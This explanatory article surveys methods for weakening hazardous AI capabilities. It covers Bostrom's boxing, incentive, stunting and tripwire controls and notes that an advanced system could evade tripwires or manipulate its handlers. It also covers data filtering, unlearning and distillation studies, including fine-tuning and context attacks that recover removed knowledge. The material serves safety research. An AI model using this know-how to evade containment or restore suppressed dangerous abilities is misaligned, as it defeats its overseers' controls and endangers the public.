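# Limiting a hazardous AI capability to a milder, predictable form

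## What it means to make a capability milder

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are useful in a weak form and dangerous in a strong one. Limiting such an ability means building or altering a system so that the dangerous form becomes weaker, narrower or harder to reach, while the system's other abilities stay roughly the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified several versions of this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before today's language models existed, and AI developers have since begun to try some of them on commercial products.

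Computer security is a convenient example because the useful ability and the dangerous one are very close. Early in 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker make it do something its owner never allowed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, 22 of them security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

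Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude the vulnerabilities they had already reported to Mozilla and asked it to write an exploit for each, meaning a tool a hacker would use to run malicious code. An exploit counted only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine. The researchers ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and Claude succeeded in two cases. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. CyberInsider's *Claude AI finds 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks of testing* points out that even those two exploits worked only because the testers had switched off some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer.

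This is close to the pattern that people who defend software would want. But Anthropic observed it in only one model, with one budget and one set of tools, and a later model or a more patient tester might close the gap. A developer would want to produce the gap on purpose and keep it, as Anthropic tried to do by experimenting with selective reductions in cyber ability while training Claude Opus 4.7. Can anyone suppress the dangerous part of an ability without weakening the useful part? And if a developer claims to have done so, how could anyone verify the claim?

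### How a language model comes to have abilities

A language model is a program that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation is long and uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. Training compares the model's prediction at each position in a large body of text with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

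Loss measures a model's error in predicting text. At each position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the loss on a whole text is the average over all positions. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, 1.39 if it gave one quarter, and zero if it was certain. Researchers usually measure loss on text they held back from training, and they can measure it separately for each subject, such as virology papers or computer code.

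Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a very large and mixed corpus and gives the model most of what it knows. Fine-tuning then takes less time and adjusts the same weights with a smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model answer questions politely, follow instructions or refuse certain requests.

A model learns to find flaws in browsers as a by-product of learning to predict text, because it predicts the next line of a program or bug report more accurately if its weights carry some information about what the program does. Nobody writes a routine for finding flaws at either stage, so a developer who wants to remove the ability has no labelled component to delete. The same text may also teach both the wanted and the unwanted skill. For example, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) observe in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*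 that the knowledge people need to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge they would need to develop biological weapons.

### What a system can do and what it does

Roland and colleagues define a capability informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task. For questions of danger, the definition needs to specify what a system can do when it is prompted well, has the right equipment and is willing. A hazardous capability is one that could cause severe harm, through either human misuse or the system's own actions. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the most a model can do. It includes better prompts, further fine-tuning and a better harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

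A model's usual behaviour is different from its capability. If a developer fine-tunes a model to decline requests for exploits, the weights that could produce an exploit may have changed very little, and a user who disguises the request may still get one. According to Roland and colleagues, refusal training, output filters and classifiers (separate models that detect risky requests or answers) all leave the underlying capability in place, and a determined user can often draw it out.

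A system could be able to attack a bank but have no motive to do so, because the attack would serve none of its goals. Motive hardly mattered in the Firefox test, since the researchers supplied the purpose, but it matters a great deal for a system that runs for days and chooses its own intermediate steps. Finally, a company can limit access without changing the model, by keeping it on its own servers and deciding who may use it and for what.

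When a system fails to do something dangerous, the capability may be absent, suppressed or blocked. It is absent if the model never learned it, suppressed if the model learned it but no longer shows it, and blocked if it is intact but some users cannot access it. Absent and suppressed capabilities can look identical from outside, so Roland and colleagues tell them apart by relearning. They fine-tune the limited model on a small fixed sample from the forbidden subject (512 passages, or roughly half a million tokens, in their larger experiments) and then measure the capability again. A suppressed capability tends to return quickly. The test simulates an attacker with modest resources. The researchers expect that an attacker with far more data or computing power would recover part of the capability even from a model that had never seen the subject.

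### Bostrom's classification, and the trouble with stunting

Bostrom had in mind systems much stronger than any that existed in 2014, which might pursue goals their makers never intended. He divided the remedies into capability control and motivation selection. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of a blog series on the book by the philosopher John Danaher, explains that capability control limits what the system can do so that it poses no threat whatever its motives are. Motivation selection tries to ensure that the system has harmless motives. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method* lists four ways to do this: direct specification (writing the goals or rules down), domesticity (giving the system only modest goals), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out good goals) and augmentation (starting from a mind with acceptable motives and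 enhancing it).

Danaher describes four methods of capability control in a companion post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. One of them, boxing, restricts the channels between the system and the world. A physical box might need a Faraday cage, because a machine could conceivably send radio signals by moving electrons in its processor. An informational box might, at the extreme, allow only typed "yes" or "no" answers. Bostrom doubted that either kind could be perfect, because a system that anyone uses has to communicate with a person, and people can be manipulated.

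Incentive methods arrange a system's surroundings so that it gains more by cooperating. In Bostrom's most specific version, the system values only certain secret numbers, or tokens, which its makers generate in advance and destroy if it tries to seize them. The total value it can obtain is capped. The next token brings it 99% of the way to the cap, the one after that covers 99% of the remaining distance, and so on, so all the tokens after the next are together worth at most 1% of the maximum. If defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries a risk below 1%, later tokens can't make up the difference, and a system that maximises expected value cooperates. Bostrom saw weaknesses in this method too. The system might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or fear that someone else will replace them, and take precautions of its own.

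Stunting limits the system itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. Tripwires are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown when, say, the system tries to communicate with the outside or approaches some threshold of ability. An advanced system might evade the tripwires, and developers who lose patience with repeated shutdowns might stop taking them seriously.

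Under the definition of capability above, stunting is the only one of the four methods that makes a capability milder, because it lowers the system's ability. Boxing and incentives leave that ability unchanged. Boxing limits the system's reach, while incentives change which actions are worthwhile for it, which is why Danaher finds that the incentives category overlaps with motivation selection. Tripwires measure ability and respond to it. Bostrom posed a dilemma about stunting, which is that a system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little is still capable enough to overcome its handicap.

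Limiting a system's data does not obviously limit what it can infer. Bostrom gives the example of a system allowed to process only facts about peptide chemistry. Data that looks narrow to the people who collected it may contain circumstantial or implied facts about much else, or may bear on other fields in ways nobody has noticed, and a strong enough reasoner could work out a good deal with no data at all. Bostrom is writing about a superintelligent mind and does not estimate how strong a system would have to be to make such inferences. Whether present models can make them is an empirical question.

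The dilemma is sharpest if ability is a single quantity. Real systems have many abilities at different levels, and participants in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, disagreed about whether that helps. One thought it made matters worse, by analogy with drugs, because sedating a whole brain is easy, while improving some of its functions and holding the others constant is hard. Another thought that having more abilities to adjust gave more chances of finding a good setting, and proposed a list of forbidden subjects that included programming languages. A third replied that programming requires a grasp of structure, which is probably part of general intelligence and so could not be removed on its own. None of them had evidence, but the prospects of any selective limit depend on the third participant's worry. The Firefox pattern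 (strong at finding, weak at exploiting) escapes Bostrom's dilemma only to the extent that two such abilities can change separately.

The same post raises the objection that all these methods only delay the problem, because while one developer keeps a system limited, a less careful developer builds an unlimited one and overtakes it. Its partial answer is that a limited system might be almost as useful as an unlimited one that shared its makers' goals, or useful enough to help reach a more stable situation. Either possibility requires a limit that barely reduces the system's other abilities.

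### Three senses of "milder" and three demands

A capability may become milder by dropping to a lower level, so that the system still performs the type of task but fails more often or manages only the easy instances. For example, a model might write working exploits for textbook flaws but not for a current browser. A capability may also become milder by covering a narrower range of subjects. A model might have full ability in general programming but almost none in virology, or analyse defensive software competently but fail at attacks on industrial equipment. The subject in which a developer wants less ability is the target domain, and the subjects in which ability should remain are the retained domain.

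The remaining sense of "milder" is that the capability is harder to reach. For example, a bank's security team gets the full model after an identity check, while an anonymous user of the same model gets refusals. The anonymous user has a milder service, but the model is unchanged. A thief who copies its weights therefore gets the full capability, which would not happen if the model itself had low ability. Restricting outside users also does nothing about harm that the system might do through its own actions. But restriction does keep the full benefit available to people who pass the check. The term "milder variant" is best kept for a version of a system in which the hazardous capability itself is weaker or narrower and the other capabilities remain.

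Whichever sense a developer has in mind, the result must meet three requirements to be of much use. First, the hazard must lie below a stated level, such as "fewer than one working exploit per thousand attempts, at a cost of up to $10,000", which a critic could check. "Less capable than our strongest model" is not enough, because the strongest model may be very dangerous. Second, the model must keep its other abilities, since otherwise deleting it would count as success. Third, the limit must hold under variation, meaning that it still applies if the inputs, tools, environment or model size change after it is measured, or if the model is trained further. A bound is an upper limit on a capability or a harm, together with the range of conditions over which its author claims it holds. A mathematical proof would be the strongest support for a bound, and ordinary testing provides weaker support.

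The Firefox result does fairly well on two of these and provides little evidence on the third. It quantifies the hazard at two exploits for about $4,000, or about $2,000 each, and the model clearly had the useful ability. But the test covered a single model over a few hundred runs, so the result doesn't bound what the same model would do with a better harness or after some fine-tuning on old exploits.

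A developer can easily meet any two of the three demands by giving up the other. Heavy stunting meets the first and last but makes the model less useful, which is one side of Bostrom's dilemma. Refusal training often keeps the model useful and lowers the measured hazard, but then fails when someone rewords the request.

### Measuring a reduction: the compute ratio

To compare methods, researchers need a scale on which to say how much of an ability a model has lost. Raw loss makes a poor one. It falls quickly at the start of training and ever more slowly afterwards, so that the same difference in loss may correspond to an hour of training or to a month of it. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training time. They take a normal model of the same size, trained on everything, and record its loss on a subject as training proceeds. They then find the point at which the normal model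 had the loss that the limited model has now. The compute ratio is that point as a share of the normal model's whole training:

compute ratio = (steps at which the normal model had the limited model's loss) ÷ (steps in the normal model's full training)

A ratio of 1 means the limited model predicts text on the subject as well as the finished normal model. The ideal milder variant would have a ratio of at least 1 on every retained subject and 0 on the target.

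Suppose a normal model's loss on some subject is proportional to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.1. Doubling the training then cuts the loss by about 7%, since 2^(−0.1) is about 0.93. If the limited model ends with a loss 5% above normal, the normal model had that loss after a share r of its training, where r^(−0.1) = 1.05, so r = 1.05^(−10), or about 0.61. An excess of 1% would give 0.91, and 20% would give 0.16. A modest gap in loss therefore corresponds to a large gap in training, and how large depends on the exponent. With −0.2 instead of −0.1, the same 5% gives 0.78. Roland and colleagues fit the curve separately for each subject. They also add a small shift to the step count, which this example omits.

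How much harm a limited model at 0.61 could do depends on where on the training curve the danger begins. If the normal model first wrote working exploits halfway through its training, the limited model is probably past that point. If the normal model learned to do so only in the last tenth, the limited model may be well short of it. A value of 0.61 does not mean 61% of the ability or 61% of the harm.

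An average score also hides which abilities a model has lost. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories and treated certain story topics as the capabilities to remove. A model with the topic "a deadline or time limit" removed scored 0.61 on that topic. A model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65, so a model can score nearly two thirds on this measure without any training on the topic. This is because predicting any story mostly requires ordinary language, which the model learns from the other stories. The paper also includes sample continuations of a story in which a boy has ten minutes left to light his fireworks. The models without the topic continued in reasonable English but dropped the time pressure entirely. This is only one prompt, but it shows how a model can score 0.61 after losing nearly everything specific to the topic.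 In another case, the same score might reflect a slight decline across the whole capability that an attacker would barely notice.

Loss measures how well a model predicts, but harm comes from completed tasks. Roland and colleagues consider loss a strong predictor of task performance but acknowledge that it may not give a complete picture. The relationship is particularly loose for hazardous tasks because most of them take many steps.

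### Why a small reduction can matter greatly, or vanish

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack with probability 0.95^10, or 60%. If training or some other intervention lowers its reliability to 80% per step, the chance of completing the attack falls to 0.8^10, or 11%, even though the change would be mild on a test of single steps.

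If the attacker can check each step and repeat it after a failure, up to three tries in all, a step fails for good only if all three tries fail. At 80% reliability, the probability of that is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. The chance of completing all ten steps is then 0.992^10, or about 92%. The weakened model with retries does much better than the original model without them.

| Reliability per step | Ten steps, one try each | Ten steps, up to three checked tries each |
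|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 92% |
| 63% | 1% | 59% |

The bottom row is perhaps the most uncomfortable for a developer. A limit that cuts reliability from 95% to 63% per step lowers the whole attack's success rate from 60% to 1%, but a harness that allows three checked tries per step brings it back to 59%.

Retrying adds very little work for the attacker, since at 80% reliability the ten steps take about twelve tries on average. An attacker who couldn't check each step would have to run the whole attack before seeing whether it worked, and would need about 22 complete runs, or up to 220 steps, for the same 92% chance of success. The protection gained by reducing reliability therefore depends heavily on whether the steps give feedback. Software usually gives a lot of feedback. A program either crashes or doesn't, and in Anthropic's test an exploit either read and wrote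 the file or failed to. A laboratory step, however, may take a week and leave the experimenter unsure whether it worked.

The arithmetic assumes that tries are independent, but often they are not. A model that fails a step through bad luck may succeed on the next try, but one that lacks a necessary fact will usually fail again. If its chance of completing one step is zero, its chance of completing the whole chain is also zero, however many tries the harness allows. So leaving a model without a piece of essential knowledge could protect far better than making it slightly worse at everything, provided that the model cannot work out the missing piece and nobody supplies it.

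## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, or removing it

A developer who wants a model to lack some essential piece of knowledge can filter the relevant text out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Alternatively, the developer can train on everything and alter the weights afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Filtering should leave the capability absent. Unlearning has the same goal, but so far it has mostly suppressed capabilities instead of removing them.

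The relearning test distinguishes a suppressed ability from a missing one by how quickly fine-tuning produces it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually just adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. If the model never had the ability, an attacker has to teach it the subject.

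The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the same work, argues that suppression after training is plausible only when people use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

Most of these experiments measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind but harmless enough to publish. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

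### Filtering documents: score, cut, train

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first needed a classifier to score every document in the corpus for harmfulness. They had no labelled documents for comparing candidate classifiers, so they had a language model write some. They labelled its answers to WMDP questions as harmful and its answers to ordinary science questions as harmless.

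The researchers compared six kinds of classifier, ranging from a list of dangerous names to a large model that checked each document against written rules. They ranked them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged documents that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that get flagged). The large model scored highest, at 0.96, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

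Next they chose a threshold and dropped every document that scored above it. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Then they trained a model from scratch on each corpus. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP, against 33.7% for the unfiltered model. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose.

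This result is modest because the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, and the filtered model kept two thirds of it. Chen and colleagues describe the unfiltered model only as medium-sized, and they did not test how much of the missing third fine-tuning would restore.

When the researchers added the large classifier as a second check on the small one, the filtered model's WMDP score went up slightly, even though the large classifier had ranked first in their comparison on synthetic documents. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ from those documents.

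Choosing a filter's threshold involves a trade-off that the F1 score doesn't show. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a corpus. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in. They used a much stricter threshold, which removed a fifth of all tokens and caught 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of the documents removed were medical.

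O'Brien and colleagues also preferred removing too much to removing too little. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the biology relevant to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the corpus. A small classifier checked the rest, with less than 1% of the compute used for training. The stronger of their two filters skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.4% of those in the smaller, higher-quality corpus used at the end of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens.

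The researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options and must assign a high probability to the correct answer. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. They observed no loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

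The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on the forbidden subject. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats. Those articles are unlikely to have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores.

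O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is small in absolute terms. The run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect data to be the attacker's bottleneck instead. WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble because it would take more expertise. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to the damage it could do.

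The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model write incorrect versions of the biothreat documents and mixed these into the training data. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text helped the models guess.

Filtering also seems to work for only some kinds of behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to prompt into toxic answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

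It is hard to find out how much commercial developers filter their training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do this kind of work but disclose almost nothing about their training data.

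### Filtering single tokens

A document can be harmless as a whole and still contain a few sentences that teach the target domain. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or remove the harmless text along with them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents.

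Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and treated biology as the closest domain to keep. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, and picked 600 features that respond to medical content. They then trained a small classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

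One version, called loss masking, keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, called removal, also skips that training, but replaces the tokens in the input with a placeholder.

With removal, the largest model had a medical loss that a normal model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures resemble the compute ratio, but they compare the compute of models of different sizes rather than the steps of a single run. The exact figure of 7,000 warrants some caution because it seems to depend on extending the normal models' curve below the smallest of them. The largest model is about 30 times the size of the smallest, so it would use only roughly 900 times the compute if the training data grows in proportion to size.

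The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and answered consumers' health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the normal model. One model wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". The models became slightly worse at biology but not at other sciences or the humanities. Restoring the largest model's medical loss to normal took nearly nine times as many fine-tuning tokens after removal as after document filtering. But for every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining.

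One worry about filtering is that a model might need to know a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the normal model, without refusing notably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material. That would also explain why their filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore could not easily set different rules for different parts of a filtered subject.

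When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A more aggressive threshold compensated for the errors in larger models, but it reduced performance somewhat in every subject.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires deciding what to remove before an expensive training run begins, while unlearning can start from a finished model and uses far less data. The usual example of unlearning is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP. RMU is still a standard comparison. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests its method against RMU on models of up to 34 billion parameters.

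RMU changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way from input to prediction. It needs a set of documents on the target domain, called the forget set, and a set on other subjects, called the retain set. Fine-tuning then minimises the sum of two terms:

RMU loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer of the model being altered, h₀ for those of the original model, and u for a fixed random direction. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards the meaningless vector c·u, so later layers receive no useful input. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were, and α sets its weight. In Glarou and Jaggi's version, which follows Li and colleagues, the update changes only three layers, leaving the other 23 in their largest model unchanged.

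After unlearning, a model can fail WMDP because the information is gone or because the model can no longer use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, fine-tuned it on some of them and tested it on the rest, choosing the facts so that nobody could guess the second group from the first. For example, if a model is retaught the birthdays of 100 people and can then also give the correct birthdays of 100 other people, unlearning must not have removed the second set.

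Fine-tuning on the accessible facts recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so most of the information was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning looks more durable when researchers test it on facts they have just added by fine-tuning, rather than on facts the model learned in pretraining.

Rathi and Radford found the same weakness. In their largest model, RMU produced a much higher medical loss than filtering did, but the loss fell sharply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. RMU needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens as token removal to return to normal. A bad score before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, yet many unlearning methods rely on it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers thirteen of these methods, notes that the ones that alter weights assume a model's answers to held-out questions are enough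 to show what it still knows.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Unlearning may fail because the resulting model behaves only roughly like one that never learned the material, and a closer match might last. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models of 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean text and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions on both languages were practically identical to the oracle's.

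When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned the language much faster. They saw the same pattern in models that had to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. A model can therefore show no knowledge of a subject in its outputs while its weights still contain a great deal of usable knowledge about it.

Lee and colleagues also used distillation, training a third model from random weights to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle, presumably because the oracle's outputs contained little Korean.

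Developers don't normally have an oracle, and if they did, they could simply use it. Lee and colleagues therefore applied existing unlearning methods, including RMU, to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a randomly initialised network. The distilled copies resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, and in some cases nearly matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The quality of the unlearned model still mattered. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forbidden operations, and its copy resisted relearning less than the other copies did.

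Distilling into a new network is expensive because it means training a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 replaces all the old weights so that training starts from scratch. Values in between keep part of the old network, which shortens the repair but leaves more of the hidden knowledge. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to score all of it.

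For a large commercial model, 60–80% of a training run still costs a great deal of money, on top of the cost of the original run. The extra cost is easier to accept if a company already distils its large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, because it could unlearn the dangerous subject before distilling. Lee and colleagues found that distillation made unlearning last longer on WMDP too, but the comparison with perfect filtering comes from the language and arithmetic experiments. English and Korean are much easier to separate than, say, vaccine research and weapons research.

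### Training against a subject during pretraining

A filter discards the documents it removes. Glarou and Jaggi use some of them as negative examples while the model is still learning. They call the method DETER and test it on medicine, with models of 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1.03 billion parameters. Their filter first removes the most medical fifth of the corpus. Pretraining then runs on the remainder, and after every 50 ordinary steps the model takes one suppression step on documents from the most medical twentieth. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are:

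ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss on retained text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

Here θ is the weights and η is the step size. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An ordinary step moves against the gradient, which improves the model's predictions. A suppression step uses gradient ascent, moving along the gradient to make predictions of medical text worse. The factor c was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest. The ordinary steps in between repair much of the incidental damage to predictions on other subjects, and the extra suppression steps add about 2% to the compute.

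Glarou and Jaggi compared gradient ascent with six more elaborate unlearning objectives on their smallest model, and it gave the best balance between resistance and general loss. The method has a poor reputation because it tends to damage a finished model's general abilities. Timing mattered far more than the choice of objective. When they applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining, in the 521-million-parameter model, restoring the medical loss took only about 5% more fine-tuning than after filtering alone. When they applied it during pretraining, restoring the loss took 13.5 times as much.

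The result also depends on how the suppression is implemented. An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients to choose its next step. When ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, the model looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The model also became much worse at biology. Keeping separate averages avoided most of the damage to biology.

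Glarou and Jaggi measure resistance by how many tokens of medical research text from the PubMed archive a model must be fine-tuned on before it predicts unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The table gives their results for the largest models. Losses are relative to the unfiltered model, and the last column is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the roughly 20.6 billion pretraining tokens.

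| Method | Added loss on biology answers | Added loss on medical answers | Tokens to restore PubMed loss | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Token filtering | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| DETER | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 0.01% |

DETER thus required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 4, 13.5 and finally 20, although the last step is a less clean comparison because c changed. RMU showed no such growth.

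An added loss of 0.59 per token on biology questions means that the model gives the tokens of correct answers about 45% less probability, on a geometric average, than the unfiltered model does. For medical answers, an added loss of 4.09 means that the per-token probability is about one sixtieth of the unfiltered model's. The filter causes most of the harm to biology, reducing the per-token probability by 36% on its own. On questions outside medicine and biology, DETER reduces the per-token probability by about 15%.

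So the method is selective, but a biologist would probably notice the difference. Reducing the damage to biology tends to weaken resistance. When Glarou and Jaggi restricted the suppression steps in their smallest model to tokens that a classifier had labelled medical, the damage to biology was smaller, but the advantage over filtering fell from 3.05 to 2.43. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting suppression after 60% of pretraining raised the advantage from 13.5 to 16 but increased the damage to biology. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, including filtering and GRAM, Anthropic's own way of confining a subject to a removable part of the network.

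### How much resistance is two million tokens?

Each fine-tuning step in these experiments used about 41,000 tokens, so document filtering resisted fine-tuning for two or three steps and DETER for about 50. Yet O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of a similar size. The two studies used different models and subjects, but much of the gap probably comes from their different definitions of recovery.

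O'Brien and colleagues test whether a model can answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi count fine-tuning only until the model predicts medical papers as well as a normal model does, and a model can make quick progress on that by learning the papers' vocabulary and format. Glarou and Jaggi's additional measurements support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on medical answers was 1.37 above normal. When its PubMed loss reached the normal level, its loss on medical answers was 1.54 above normal, so it had learned to predict medical papers without getting any better at medical questions.

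The DETER model of the same size improved on medical answers, from 5.33 above normal to 2.32, but it also remained far from normal. Its added loss on general questions rose from 0.28 to 0.71, so the attacker would have improved the model's medical answers while making its general answers worse. These measurements suggest that restoring useful medical ability takes more than the estimated 2.09 million tokens, though nobody knows how many more.

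However, the advantage of 20 may overestimate what DETER adds. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their largest models to about 16 million tokens. By then, DETER's loss on medical answers was still above the document-filtered model's, but it had converged with the token-filtered model's. DETER's large lead over token filtering on PubMed text had not carried over to answering questions.

Two million tokens is very little in terms of computing power. In terms of data, if a research paper runs to about 7,000 tokens, then 0.10 million tokens is about 14 papers and 2.09 million is about 300. An attacker could find 300 medical papers in minutes. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that truly dangerous text is scarce and takes experts to assemble, having to collect 20 times as much of it could be a serious obstacle. That remains a guess, because Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine, in models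 far smaller than commercial ones, and pretrained each model only once. They themselves claim only to have raised the cost under the attacks they tried. (Research on certified unlearning looks for proofs of removal rather than tests of it.)

### Supplying the missing knowledge at run time

Someone can supply the missing knowledge without changing the weights, either by putting it in the prompt or by giving the model a search tool to find it. In the ten-step attack discussed earlier, a missing fact reduces the chance of success to zero only until someone supplies it.

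O'Brien and colleagues tested this objection on their own models. They had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology abstracts that an expert could answer from memory but a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts but lacked the knowledge without them. Models trained with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract, so the researchers combined it with filtering, and the combination held up best across their attacks. But no model, even with both defences, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the abstracts.

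The researchers have two replies. One is that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact that the person would understand, but less so when the person cannot make sense of the search results, because explaining difficult material is one of the main things people use language models for. The experiment provides little evidence about that case, since the abstracts made the questions trivial even for non-experts. It tested whether a model could read an answer off a page, not whether a model with no background in a field could work through twenty technical papers and combine their findings. The small models in Rathi and Radford's study almost always misused medical terms that appeared in their prompts, so a lack of background does hinder models of that size, though larger models may cope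 better.

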